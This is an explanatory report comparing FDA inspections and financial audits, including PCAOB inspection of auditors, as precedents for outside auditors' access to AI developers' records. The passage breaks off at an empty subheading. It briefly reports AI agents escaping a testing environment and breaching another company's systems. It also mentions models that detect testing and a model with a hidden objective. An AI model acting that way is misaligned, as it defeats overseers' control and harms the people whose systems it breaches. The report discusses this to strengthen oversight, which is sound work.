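# Drug Inspection and Financial Audit as Models for Auditors' Access to AI Companies' Records

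## What is being compared, and why would an AI auditor need a company's private records?

In several industries, the law requires companies to show outsiders records they would never publish. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) read drug manufacturers' production and clinical-trial records. Accounting firms read the private books of companies listed on stock exchanges, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandal at Enron, reads the accounting firms' own files. Some lawmakers and researchers want outsiders to have comparable access to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and a few recent laws move in that direction. AI companies have been reluctant, citing trade secrets and privacy. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the dispute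 as unresolved.

Auditors in other fields ordinarily have this kind of access. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 13 audit systems, covering subjects as different as organic labels, nursing homes and greenhouse gas reports, and found that every one gave auditors some way to get otherwise confidential information. Outsiders who wanted to examine AI products, by contrast, were struggling to get access.

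### Who reads whose records

An inspection, in the strict sense, is an examination of a firm's premises and records by a public authority or a body with statutory powers. An audit is an examination by an outside party that ends in a stated opinion on whether claims or conduct meet a standard. Writers on AI often use "audit" for both. Raji and colleagues, for instance, list the FDA's checks on clinical trials as audits. The looser usage makes it easy to miss that drugs and finance involve three different relationships:

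| | Drug inspection | Financial audit | Inspection of the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads | FDA inspectors | A private accounting firm | PCAOB inspectors |
| What they read | The manufacturer's own records | The client company's books | The accounting firm's file on the audit |
| Who chooses the reader | The government | The client, which also pays | The PCAOB |
| What the reader produces | A written report of bad conditions or practices | An opinion on the client's financial statements | Comments on weaknesses in the audit |

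In drug inspection, the government reads the company's records directly. Under 21 U.S.C. § 374, FDA inspectors who present credentials and a written notice may enter a drug factory at reasonable times. They may examine the records, files, papers, processes and controls that bear on whether the drugs there are adulterated, misbranded or otherwise illegal to sell. For clinical trials, they may also copy records and use the electronic systems that hold them.

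In a financial audit, the client company picks and pays a private accounting firm, which examines the books and gives an opinion on whether the financial statements meet accounting standards. The auditors keep workpapers that record what they examined, what they found and why their conclusion follows. The usual test of good workpapers, as the Journal of Accountancy described it when reporting on a guide to PCAOB inspections, is that an experienced auditor who had no part in the audit should be able to understand its conclusions.

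The PCAOB's inspectors examine accounting firms' workpapers. They choose some of a firm's audits, and under the PCAOB's procedures for 2026 the firm has no opportunity to limit or influence the choice. According to the PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin*, inspectors review portions of the selected audits and also assess the firm's system of quality control. They do not redo the audits. According to the PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections*, they read the workpapers, interview the audit team, and discuss any apparent deficiency with the firm. If they still think the deficiency is real, they send a written comment, and the firm may reply in writing.

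People often confuse the financial audit with the PCAOB's inspection because both involve reading confidential files about the same client. Raji and colleagues' table, for example, has a single row for financial statements, labeled with the PCAOB and the Securities and Exchange Commission (the US stock market regulator), but the entries in that row describe the private accounting firm.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a body modeled on the PCAOB, an "auditor of auditors", for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Such a body could discover that an AI auditor had done careless work, but it would not by itself give anyone access to an AI company's records, because the workpapers it read would contain only what the auditors had already seen. It would be of little use unless someone first had the kind of access that an accounting firm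 or the FDA has. Copying the financial system would also send a company's secrets to more organizations than drug inspection does, first to the auditor and then, in the workpapers, to the auditor's regulator.

### Trade secrets, disclosure and publication

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) for the chapter on trade-secret crimes sets two conditions for a trade secret. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have independent economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Nearly any business, scientific or technical information can qualify, including formulas, processes, compilations and computer code. A drug company's manufacturing process can be a trade secret, and so, plausibly, can an AI company's training code or its method for selecting and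 mixing training data. An internal memo about a known safety flaw is less clearly a trade secret, since its value to a competitor is less obvious.

The FDA uses a narrower definition of a trade secret for the records it holds. Its disclosure regulations, as they stand in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), require a trade secret to relate directly to the process of making goods. The FDA still protects some other business data, because it also refuses to release confidential commercial or financial information. This means valuable data of a type that owners customarily hold in strict confidence, whether or not it relates to production.

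Compelled disclosure is a legal duty to show information to a particular inspector or auditor, whereas publication shows it to everyone, competitors included. The U.S. Supreme Court explained how differently the two affect a trade secret in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), a case about test data that a pesticide maker had submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency. Owners lose their property right in a secret if they make it public or reveal it to people who have no obligation to protect it. An inspector who has that obligation can therefore read the secret without ending the owner's right. The Court also quoted its 1919 ruling that a manufacturer's right to keep compounds and processes secret is subject to the state's power to require a fair description of the product.

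The FDA's regulations allow it to disclose a record without making it public. If the agency gives a record to one member of the public, it must normally give it to anyone else who asks. That rule does not apply when it shares the record with Congress, another federal department or foreign government officials, so the public gains no right to see it. Government employees who receive a record exempt from public disclosure come under the same restrictions as the FDA's own staff.

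So a company can have good reason to refuse a journalist's request for records that contain trade secrets, yet have no grounds to refuse an inspector's. Secrecy is still a reason to care about who the inspector is and what happens to the copies.

### What an AI company holds

A model of the kind behind a chatbot consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer sets the weights through training rather than by hand. A program goes through many examples and gradually adjusts the weights until the model's outputs improve. Further rounds of training then shape how the model behaves toward users. The company accumulates records at every stage.

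The training data are the text, images and other material from which the model learns, including examples that people produce for the purpose. An auditor might search them for private or copyrighted material, or for examples planted by an attacker. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse content that others had overlooked in widely used training datasets. Companies also have the code that prepares the data and runs the training, and the settings engineers chose for each run.

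Training logs record which runs took place, when, and on what hardware. Brundage and colleagues include them in a long list of things an auditor might ask for, along with saved copies of earlier versions of a model and accounts of how the company used its computing power. An auditor could look for a large undeclared training run by comparing the computing the company declared with the computing its machines logged. This is technically hard to do well, and Brundage and colleagues expect less demanding audits to accept the company's computing figures without checking them.

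Developers publish some of the results of their own tests, but the underlying files also include the test questions, the scoring rules, and the model's full answers. With these files, an auditor can check whether the company reported all its results or only the favorable ones. Incident reports describe what went wrong inside the company or after release, and complaints from users and warnings from outside researchers often describe the same problems from outside the company.

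Decision records are the least technical items on the list and the closest to what inspectors and auditors read in other industries. They include approval emails, request tickets, minutes of board meetings, and message threads in which staff raise concerns with their managers. An auditor can use them to work out who approved a release and what that person had been told. Where these records are sparse, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors interview staff.

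### Four kinds of access

The usual terms for access in the AI debate come from Casper and colleagues. They took "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" from security and software testing, and added "outside-the-box" themselves.

An auditor with black-box access can only send a model inputs and see its outputs, roughly like anyone who uses a chatbot. White-box access lets the auditor examine or modify the model's weights and internal computations. The auditor can watch the intermediate values the model computes, calculate how a small change in the input would alter the result, or train the model further to see whether a suppressed ability comes back. Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as seeing the probability the model gave to each possible next word. Outside-the-box access covers records beyond the model itself, such as training data, code, documentation and internal test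 results.

The four kinds of access do not form a single scale from least to most. According to Casper and colleagues' summary, an auditor with complete white-box access still cannot evaluate the training data or the developer's methods, and an auditor who has only the records cannot run any tests. Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues classify it as outside-the-box. Casper and colleagues' 2024 definition works better for a comparison with drugs and finance, because production histories, ledgers and meeting minutes are all outside-the-box material. Neither drug inspection nor financial audit has an obvious equivalent of examining a model's weights.

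Deeper access increases the risk of leaks, which could expose a developer's trade secrets and, if they let outsiders misuse a model, harm the public. Casper and colleagues think safeguards could reduce the risk from auditors to about the level a company already accepts from its own employees, whom rival developers regularly try to recruit. Black-box access also carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can use ordinary queries to extract training data or build a cheaper imitation of a model.

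### Why not just test the model?

Testing shows how a model behaves only on the inputs testers try. There are far too many possible inputs to cover, so testers can prove that a failure exists but can rarely prove that none does. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Some models can now detect when they are being tested, and a company may use some systems only in-house, where outsiders cannot query them. Records provide evidence of how the developer made the model and what its staff knew. If the people who rated the model's answers during training were unrepresentative, the auditor has a clue about which biases to test for. If an internal report describes a dangerous ability, the auditor can ask what the company did next. Records can also show that a safety team objected to a release,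 which querying the model would not reveal.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access, and doubt that auditors usually need access to the whole development process. They reason that with black-box access, an auditor can attribute the results of a query to the system itself, reuse the same test on models of different design, and work without seeing proprietary code or data. But they accept that black-box tests don't show what developers intended or whether they follow good practice. Company records are most directly relevant to those two questions, so Cen and Alur's position conflicts less than it seems to with the case for giving auditors access to records.

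The experimental evidence is mixed and only partly addresses the value of private records. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and its access to the internals of the model under audit. For estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, more queries and a larger auditor mattered more than deeper access. For catching a developer who had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another, access to the internals was decisive. They did not test the value of documents, and mention documentation and logs only as a possible extension. They also cite an earlier auditing game in which a team with the weights and the training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not. This gives some support to the case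 for access, but the successful team had both the weights and the data, so it is hard to say which made the difference.

AI companies currently set the terms on which outsiders see their records. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers conducted the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. In financial audit, by contrast, an accounting firm has no say in which of its audits the PCAOB inspects.

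Drug and financial regulators have had decades to work out how an outsider can read a company's secrets without spreading them. How do they do it, and how well has it worked? Would their solutions also work for AI companies, whose records include more training data than any person could read and model weights that are nearly the product itself?

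## What may FDA inspectors see, and how does an inspection run?

The FDA's power to enter drug factories and read their records comes from section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. § 374). The 1938 Act required inspectors to get permission before entering, but another provision made it a crime to refuse them. The Supreme Court found this contradiction unconstitutional in 1952, and Congress removed the permission requirement the next year. The amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Inspection* section list the later additions: access to records on prescription drugs in 1962, access to records on nonprescription drugs in 1997, authority to request records before a visit in 2012, and a detailed paragraph on clinical trials in 2022.

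The FDA does not have to suspect anything before it inspects a drug plant. The written notice that its inspectors present covers the whole inspection, even if it takes several days. They must keep within reasonable limits and act in a reasonable manner. Congress left "reasonable" undefined on purpose. According to Fleder, in *Administrative Inspections by the Food and Drug Administration* (1989), a Senate committee thought it would be impossible to specify in advance what was reasonable in every case. (John Fleder directed the Justice Department office that represented the FDA in court, so the article gives the government's side.)

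How much inspectors may read depends on the product. In any food, drug or cosmetics plant they may examine the equipment, materials, containers and labeling. In a food plant, they may read records only when certain further conditions apply. In a drug plant, any record that bears on a possible violation is open to them. Congress then took some kinds of data back out:

| Closed to inspectors | Exception that stays open |
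|---|---|
| Financial data | None |
| Pricing data | None |
| Sales data | Shipment data |
| Personnel data | Qualifications of technical and professional staff |
| Research data | Data on new drugs, and some other products, that FDA rules make subject to reporting or inspection |

The exceptions follow from what an inspector needs to know. Shipping records show where a bad lot went, and a chemist's qualifications help show whether to trust the chemist's results. The company's earnings from the drug matter much less. The exclusions apply to factory inspections. The 2022 paragraph on clinical trials has no such list and covers all records related to the studies.

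A company cannot keep a manufacturing record from FDA inspectors by filing it with records they may not see. In its *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements*, the FDA describes firms that kept details of product complaints and investigations only in their human resources systems, which the firms considered largely off limits. The agency says that it may inspect those records wherever they are, and that a firm cannot use records closed to the FDA to prove that it followed the rules. A firm also cannot withhold a manufacturing record just because its lawyers produced it, though it may black out anything the FDA has no right to see.

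### Why inspectors leave internal audits alone

The FDA has also chosen not to use all of its power. Under a policy guide from the FDA (2007), inspectors on routine visits do not read or copy reports of audits a company carries out under its own written quality assurance program. The policy is meant to encourage "candid and meaningful" audits, since a manager who expects the government to read a report has a reason to leave out the worst findings.

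Inspectors may still ask for written certification that the audits took place and that the company made any necessary corrections. They can read the audit reports in litigation, under some warrants, and when they have a specific reason to investigate the sponsor of a clinical trial. The exemption covers only the audit report. In an example from the FDA's questions and answers, an internal audit finds a problem with a mixing step and the company changes the mixing time. The company may throw away the report of a routine audit once it has verified the corrections, but it must keep and show inspectors the revised instructions and the records of any investigation into the affected batches.

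This is a real sacrifice, since an internal audit may be the most useful document a firm has. The policy guide contains no evidence that audits are more candid as a result. The FDA has changed course for medical devices. Since February 2, 2026, its inspectors may read device makers' internal audits, audits of suppliers and management reviews, according to the FAQ on its *Quality Management System Regulation*. The FDA's reason was that device makers already have to give these documents to other regulators, so showing them to the FDA would add no burden. It did not argue that the old concern about candor was mistaken. In *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, an FDA official is quoted as saying that investigators still need a reason to open these files, such as violations already found in how a firm manages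 risk.

An AI company's internal safety reviews raise the same difficulty. An outside auditor would learn a lot from them, but staff might write them differently if they knew the auditor would read them.

### A factory inspection from notice to warning letter

Investigators work from the FDA's *Investigations Operations Manual* (2026). It describes three general types of inspection: routine surveillance, inspections connected with an application to sell a new product, and "for-cause" inspections, which follow a complaint or other sign of trouble. The FDA usually gives drug plants no warning of routine or for-cause inspections, but it generally calls ahead before inspecting a plant for a pending application and before most inspections abroad.

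On arrival, the investigator shows credentials and issues Form 482, the notice of inspection. Abroad, the credentials are enough. An introductory meeting and a walk through the plant normally follow. If someone has complained that workers fill in production records after the fact, for example, the manual suggests visiting the production area before the meeting. Over the following days, the investigator asks for records, watches the process, takes photographs, perhaps collects samples, and from time to time tells the managers about the findings so far.

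Before leaving, the investigator gives the most senior person present a Form 483, which lists the objectionable conditions found. Section 704 requires a written report only of filth, contamination and insanitary conditions, but in practice the form covers other violations, including bad record-keeping. It records the investigator's judgment, not the agency's final decision. The firm can dispute the observations or explain how it will fix the problems, and it usually tries to reply within 15 business days.

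The FDA then puts the inspection in one of three classes. "No Action Indicated" means it found nothing serious enough to pursue. "Voluntary Action Indicated" means it found problems but will leave the firm to correct them. "Official Action Indicated" means it is considering or recommending regulatory action. Often the FDA sends a warning letter, in which it lists the violations, demands a plan to correct them and threatens legal action if the firm fails to act. It publishes these letters with confidential material removed. It can also ask a court to seize the drugs or order the firm to stop the violations.

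### Following one failed test

Suppose an inspector uses the manufacturer's records to investigate a pharmacist's complaint that tablets from one lot did not seem to work. The records show that the lot passed its strength test, with 97 percent of the labeled amount of the active ingredient, above the 90 percent minimum.

The inspector starts with the complaint file, which must include the lot number if the company knows it, and then asks for the batch record, the complete production and control history of that lot. *General requirements* and neighboring sections of the Code of Federal Regulations require it to include a checked and signed copy of the master instructions; the dates, equipment, ingredients and weights for each significant step; the test results; the actual yield; and the names of the people who did and checked the work. Nothing in this record looks wrong. The inspector notes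 who tested the tablets and when.

The inspector next reads the laboratory file. The strength test used chromatography, which separates the substances in a sample and plots each one as a peak whose size shows how much is present. The file shows no problem with the lot. It contains a printed chart with a normal peak, the calculation that gives 97 percent, and the initials of the chemist and a second reviewer.

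But the FDA points out in its questions and answers that a printed chart does not generally show the order in which the machine ran its samples, the settings used to measure the peak, or the audit trail, which is the software's log of who did what and when. The company must therefore keep the electronic record and make it available to inspectors. When the inspector opens it, the audit trail shows that the chemist ran a sample from the same lot the previous afternoon and got 84 percent, a result missing from the laboratory file.

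The first test may have failed because the chemist made a mistake in preparing the sample, and not because the tablets are weak. If a batch fails any of its specifications, the regulations require the company to investigate thoroughly and record its conclusions in writing, even if it has already shipped the batch. The investigation must extend to other batches that may have the same problem. The inspector therefore asks for the written record. If it gives good evidence of a laboratory error, the second test may be valid. If nobody investigated, the inspector has at least two observations for the Form 483: the missing investigation, and a laboratory file that leaves out data the company was required to keep.

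The inspector can also use inventory records to find which other lots contain the same delivery of active ingredient, and equipment logs to find what else went through the same machines. If a weak delivery of the ingredient caused the bad result, several other products may be affected.

The right to read records would have achieved little here without the rules about keeping them. Those rules required the company to save all the data from each test, record who performed it, and have the records ready for inspection and copying. The company also had to keep the batch record for at least a year after the drug's expiration date (or, for some nonprescription drugs without one, three years after distribution). If the company could lawfully have kept only the final printout, the inspector would have seen a passing result and moved on. Likewise, if an AI developer had no duty to keep the results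 of failed safety tests, an auditor would see only the passing ones.

### Checking a trial against the patient's chart

When a company applies to sell a new drug, the FDA bases its decision largely on figures the company submits. To check them, it inspects those involved in the trial, including the sponsor (the company behind it), contractors, the doctors who treated the patients, and the ethics committees that approved the research. The FDA calls this program bioresearch monitoring.

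The FDA's *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections* (2025) describes inspections that support the review of a particular application, periodic inspections of places such as laboratories and ethics committees, and inspections that follow a complaint or a report of a problem. An inspection may cover all of a site's work or only part of it. The FDA announces only some inspections in advance. It inspects trials abroad when their results matter to a decision in the United States.

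The sequence is much the same as in a factory. In the United States the investigator issues a notice of inspection, then examines the records and discusses any problems with the site. According to IPN's *FDA guidance (Dec 2025)*, a summary by a Portuguese institute, the FDA may then issue a Form 483, to which it encourages a written response within 15 business days. It puts the inspection in one of the same three classes and gives the site a full inspection report once it has closed the case. A warning letter may follow here too. The FDA can also disqualify a doctor from conducting trials of experimental drugs, after offering a hearing.

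The evidence differs. Suppose a company reports in its application that patient 27 at a certain hospital had no heart attack during a one-year trial. The inspector brings the company's list of results for that hospital and first compares it with the case report form, on which hospital staff recorded the patient's results for the sponsor, and the two match. The inspector then asks for the source data, in this case the patient's hospital chart, and finds a discharge note from the eighth month that describes a heart attack.

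A nurse may have overlooked the note when filling in the form, or somebody may have entered the heart attack and later deleted it. An inspector with access to the hospital's electronic systems can check the entry's change log, which should show who made any deletion and when. The inspector would also look at other patients' charts, because one copying error means much less than a pattern of missing heart attacks. If the pattern is bad enough, the FDA can leave the hospital's results out of its analysis.

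This check, too, depends on a duty to keep records. The FDA's *Federal Regulations for Clinical Investigators* require doctors who run trials to keep adequate and accurate case histories of everything relevant they observe. They must also account for the drug, including the dates, quantities and use by patients. *Inspection of investigator's records and reports*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows FDA staff to read, copy and verify these records. Doctors must reveal patients' names only if particular cases need closer study, or if there is reason to believe that the patients or results in the records are not real.

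Congress set out the FDA's powers to inspect trials in detail only in December 2022, in section 704(a)(5). It described the new paragraph as a clarification and barred anyone from inferring that the FDA had lacked these powers before. The paragraph lets inspectors examine trial data and the equipment and procedures that produced them. It leaves existing protections for trade secrets in force.

### What it costs to refuse

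The FDA's policy guide *Inspectional Authority; Refusal to Permit Inspection* states that inspectors do not need a company's permission to inspect it. Anyone who refuses them entry, or refuses to let them see or copy records they are entitled to, commits a prohibited act under section 301 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and can face criminal penalties. Fleder mentions a drug company and two of its officers who pleaded guilty to felony charges under these provisions in 1986.

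In 2012 Congress added section 501(j), which treats a drug as adulterated if the owner or operator of the plant where it was made delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses to allow one. This applies even if nothing is wrong with the drug. Selling an adulterated drug is illegal, so a manager who keeps an inspector away from one filing cabinet could make everything the plant produces unlawful to sell. Criminal charges for obstruction require a prosecutor to take on the case, whereas the 2012 rule puts the company's sales at risk immediately.

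The FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device Inspection* (2024) gives examples of conduct that may count as obstructing an inspection in these ways. Some are crude, such as sending the staff home and telling the inspector that the plant is not producing anything. Others are easier to pass off as ordinary inconvenience, such as leaving the inspector in a conference room for an unreasonable time without the necessary documents, or stopping production so that there is nothing to watch. Several involve electronic records, such as deleting columns from a spreadsheet before handing it over, exporting a report without all the data fields, or locking a worksheet so that the inspector cannot search or sort it. An auditor who received an AI developer's test results as a locked summary would have much the same problem.

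A company can defend itself with a reasonable explanation. For example, it may need time to collect a large volume of records or bring them from another site, or it may require an inspector to put on protective clothing before entering a sterile area. The guidance is not legally binding, so a company could argue in court that its conduct was reasonable even if the FDA disagreed.

Refusing an inspection has a different consequence for laboratory and animal studies. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, if the testing facility turns inspectors away, the FDA will not consider the study in support of an application. The applicant must still submit any results that the law otherwise requires, so a company cannot avoid submitting those results by refusing inspection, even if they are unfavorable.

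### When does the FDA need a warrant?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and the courts usually treat a search without a warrant as unreasonable. This protects businesses as well as homes. In 1978, the Supreme Court held that federal workplace-safety inspectors could not insist on entering a business without a warrant. The FDA relies on an exception for closely regulated industries. The Court applied it to liquor sellers in 1970, gun dealers in 1972, mines in 1981 and automobile junkyards in 1987. In the mining case, the Court said that a warrant may be unnecessary if Congress reasonably considers surprise searches essential to a regulatory scheme, and if the regulation is so extensive and well defined that the owner must know inspections will come.

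The Supreme Court has never held that the drug industry falls within this exception, but lower courts have. In 1981, as Fleder notes, a federal appeals court upheld warrantless inspection of drug makers because nearly every phase of the industry was heavily regulated, and several other courts agreed. Others disagreed, including a federal court in Missouri in 1977. The Supreme Court has since read the exception narrowly. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it said that it had recognized only those four industries in 45 years, and it refused to add hotels. There is still a good case for including the drug industry, given how long and how thoroughly the government has regulated it.

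The power to inspect without a warrant also does not include the power to enter by force. In the 1970 liquor case, federal agents broke into a locked storeroom after the owner refused to open it. The Court ruled against them because Congress had made refusal punishable by a fine and had not authorized forcible entry. If a drug company refuses to cooperate, the FDA can seek punishment afterward, but to get inside promptly it usually asks a judge for a warrant. Its 2008 inspection manual, which the FDA has since replaced, told investigators that they needed a warrant for business premises only where they met or expected a refusal.

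Refusals seem to lead to warrant requests only rarely, at least on old figures. In fiscal 1988, the FDA carried out more than 20,000 inspections of all kinds and asked the Justice Department to obtain warrants in only 12 cases. Fleder took this as a sign that companies accept inspection, though it may also reflect fear of the penalties. The 12 cases also exclude disputes that a government lawyer resolved with a phone call.

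Records are a harder case than premises. In the late 1980s, federal appeals courts disagreed over whether workplace-safety inspectors could demand an employer's injury records without a warrant or subpoena. In *Patel*, the hotels won because police could demand their guest registers without giving them a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. AI developers have no long history of close regulation, so a law letting government inspectors read their files without a warrant would be open to the same challenge. Legislators could reduce that risk by letting a developer contest a demand before facing a penalty.

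### Records without a visit

Under section 704(a)(4), the FDA can demand any record it could read during an inspection, either before a visit or in place of one. Congress introduced this power for drug manufacturers in 2012 and extended it to device makers and clinical-trial sites in 2022. The FDA must describe the records it wants and explain why it wants them before or instead of an inspection. The company must provide them within a reasonable time, on paper or electronically, at its own expense. If it fails to do so without a good explanation, the FDA may treat this as delaying or limiting an inspection, with the same consequences for the drug.

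The reasonable time for producing records depends on the request. According to RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on alternative inspection tools*, the FDA may ask for records within 15 US business days when it is assessing a factory for a pending drug application. That guidance does not cover routine surveillance, for-cause inspections or clinical trials. The FDA's more general June 2025 guidance on "remote regulatory assessments" does apply to trial sites. These assessments are entirely remote and can include remote interactive evaluations and requests for records. The FDA does not classify them as inspections, and does not intend to conduct one at the same time as an inspection of the same site.

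The FDA can use records it obtains this way to meet some requirements for inspecting a plant before approving a drug, or to settle problems from an earlier inspection. That saves travel, and inspectors who do visit can arrive knowing what to look for. But the company also learns what interests the FDA and has days or weeks to prepare its answer. In the invented case of the failed strength test, an inspector at the plant could have gone from the printout to the audit trail within minutes, while a remote official would have had to know to ask for it. Congress kept the FDA's power to inspect in person even when a company has already sent its records.

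## How do financial auditors get into a company's books, and who checks the auditors?

A financial auditor in the United States gets access to a company's books because the company hired it. Unlike an FDA inspector, who can arrive with a written notice and demand batch records, the auditor has no power to enter and demand the ledgers. Under PCAOB rules, the accounting firm must agree on written terms with the client's audit committee (the directors who oversee the audit). Those terms include management's responsibility to make all financial records and relevant information available.

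The contract gives the auditor leverage because a listed company must have an audit. Securities law requires the company to file annual financial statements with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), together with an independent accountant's report. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and allows only accounting firms registered with it to write that report. Because the company needs the report, the auditor can in practice ask for nearly anything that bears on the accounts, including the sales and pricing data that Congress excluded from FDA inspections of drug factories.

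Auditors' access to a company's books can rest on a contract or on a statute. In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 gives auditors a right to see the books at all times, and employees who don't answer an auditor's questions promptly may be committing an offense. Lawmakers who want auditors to read AI companies' records could choose either method.

### When the client withholds evidence

Suppose a client's books show that a customer owes it $30 million, and the client won't let the auditor write to the customer to confirm the debt. The auditor should ask why, since the refusal may be a sign of fraud. The auditor can also look for other evidence. If bank records show that the customer paid in full a month later, the auditor may not need the letter.

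If no other evidence will do, the auditor faces a scope limitation, a restriction that keeps it from evidence it needs for an opinion. It then can't give the usual "unqualified" opinion, which under the PCAOB's *AS 3101* requires the auditor to have followed PCAOB standards and concluded that the financial statements are fair in all material respects. *AS 3105* describes the alternatives. In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the statements except for the effects of a particular matter. In a disclaimer, it reports that it cannot give an opinion. According to the passage of *AS 3105* that the Center for Audit Quality (2020) quotes, scope restrictions can lead to a qualified opinion if the auditor has decided not to disclaim. If the client imposed a significant restriction, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim.

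Neither report accuses the company of false accounts. An auditor who has found that the accounts are materially wrong can give an adverse opinion, but one who hasn't seen the evidence doesn't know whether they are wrong. An AI auditor would similarly need to distinguish a developer whose safety claims are false from one that won't let anybody check them.

A private company that receives a qualified opinion might only have to explain it to its bank. For a listed company, the SEC's staff does not accept a disclaimer, or an opinion qualified for a scope limitation, as meeting the filing requirement, so the company's annual filing is deficient. The stock exchange can then start proceedings to delist the company, and the SEC can eventually revoke the registration of its shares. A listed company therefore usually has to produce the evidence or go without a usable audit.

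The auditor can also resign. A listed company must report this to the SEC within four business days and disclose certain disagreements with the departing auditor, including disagreements about the scope of the audit. It must also ask the auditor to state in a letter whether it agrees with the company's account. Investors and any firm considering taking over the audit can see these filings.

Ernst & Young resigned in October 2024 during its first audit of Super Micro Computer, which makes servers for AI. It had raised several concerns, including whether the company was telling it everything, and wrote that it could no longer rely on what management and the audit committee told it. Ernst & Young could not force the company to hand over documents, but the company's shares lost about a third of their value on the day news of the resignation came out. A committee of the board later reported no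 evidence of misconduct by management, and a new auditor gave an unqualified opinion on the accounts in February 2025.

This leverage has limits. An auditor that walks away loses the client's fees, and the threat works only because the law requires the company to have the auditor's opinion. If an AI developer could sell its models without one, it could refuse an auditor's request and carry on after the auditor resigned.

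The law is stricter about deception than about refusal. Under an SEC rule required by Sarbanes-Oxley, a company's directors and officers may not make materially false or misleading statements to the auditor, or leave out material facts needed to keep their statements from being misleading. Neither they nor anyone acting under their direction may coerce, manipulate or mislead the auditor in ways that could make the financial statements materially misleading. This could include a customer who signs a false confirmation of a debt. If a company openly refuses to produce a contract, its auditor can report a scope limitation. If the finance chief produces the contract but hides a side letter that cancels half of it, the auditor may never know that anything is missing, but the rule gives the SEC grounds to act if the letter is discovered later.

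### What goes in the auditor's file

An auditor with full access can still do careless work. The PCAOB's *AS 1215* sets rules for workpapers so that others can check the audit. The workpapers must allow an experienced outside auditor to understand what the team did, when and how extensively, what it found, and who did and reviewed the work. Being "experienced" includes having studied the company's industry, so the workpapers do not have to explain how banks or drug companies operate.

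An audit file needs more detail on accounting estimates than on simple facts because estimates involve more judgment. For a sample of invoices, the file may identify the source and the method of selection, such as every 40th invoice from October to December, starting with number 452. Another auditor could then find the same invoices without copies in the file. For significant contracts, however, the file should include copies or abstracts. An auditor of an AI developer could likewise record which training data files it sampled and how, and so keep fewer of the developer's secrets in its own office. A later reviewer would then depend on the developer to preserve the originals.

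The standard also requires auditors to keep any information they identify on a significant issue that contradicts their final conclusion, along with a record of how they responded to it. They must document disagreements about significant matters and how they were resolved, and a team member who still disagrees with the conclusion should record that in the file. In an audit of an AI developer, a similar rule would preserve the objection of an evaluator who thought a model was unsafe but was overruled.

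Auditors must now assemble their complete file within 14 days of releasing the audit report, down from 45, according to the SEC's notice of the change. Bramwell's *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* attributes the change to the faster assembly of electronic workpapers and to the reduced opportunity to alter them improperly. For firms that issued audit reports for more than 100 listed companies in 2024, the new limit applies to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2024. Smaller firms got another year. Most of their clients use the calendar year as their financial year, so the first audits under the new limit are those of the 2026 accounts.

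The 14 days are for putting the file in order. The auditor must have done all the necessary work and gathered sufficient evidence before releasing the report. After the deadline, the team may add documents if it records the date added, who prepared them and why they were added, but it may not delete any.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act itself requires auditors to keep the file for seven years. Congress was responding to the conduct of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which had shredded large quantities of documents about its client in 2001 as the SEC began asking questions.

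### How a PCAOB inspection proceeds

The PCAOB's power over accounting firms comes from registration. To register, a firm must consent to produce documents and testimony when the PCAOB asks for them. A firm that refuses can lose its registration, and with it the right to audit listed companies. Every year, the PCAOB inspects the firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects those that audit fewer at least once every three years.

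The PCAOB selects most of the audits it inspects because something about the client or the audit suggests a higher risk of error, and it selects some at random. Inspectors concentrate on the parts of each audit where mistakes are most likely, such as revenue or a difficult estimate. They read the workpapers, question the audit team and exchange written comments with the firm. The PCAOB then prepares a report with a public and a non-public part.

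Part I of the report is public. Its most serious findings appear in Part I.A, which describes audits where the PCAOB believes the firm issued its opinion without enough evidence. The rest of Part I covers other breaches, including those of the independence rules. The report refers to clients by letters, such as "Issuer A", so an investor usually can't tell which company's audit was deficient. The firm's response appears with the report.

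Part II contains criticisms of the firm's system of quality control, meaning how it trains, supervises and checks its auditors. The criticisms stay confidential if the firm fixes the problems to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months. Otherwise, the PCAOB publishes them. This gives the firm a strong reason to fix the problems, but for at least a year, clients choosing an auditor don't know about weaknesses that may affect all of the firm's work.

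### An estimate with nothing behind it

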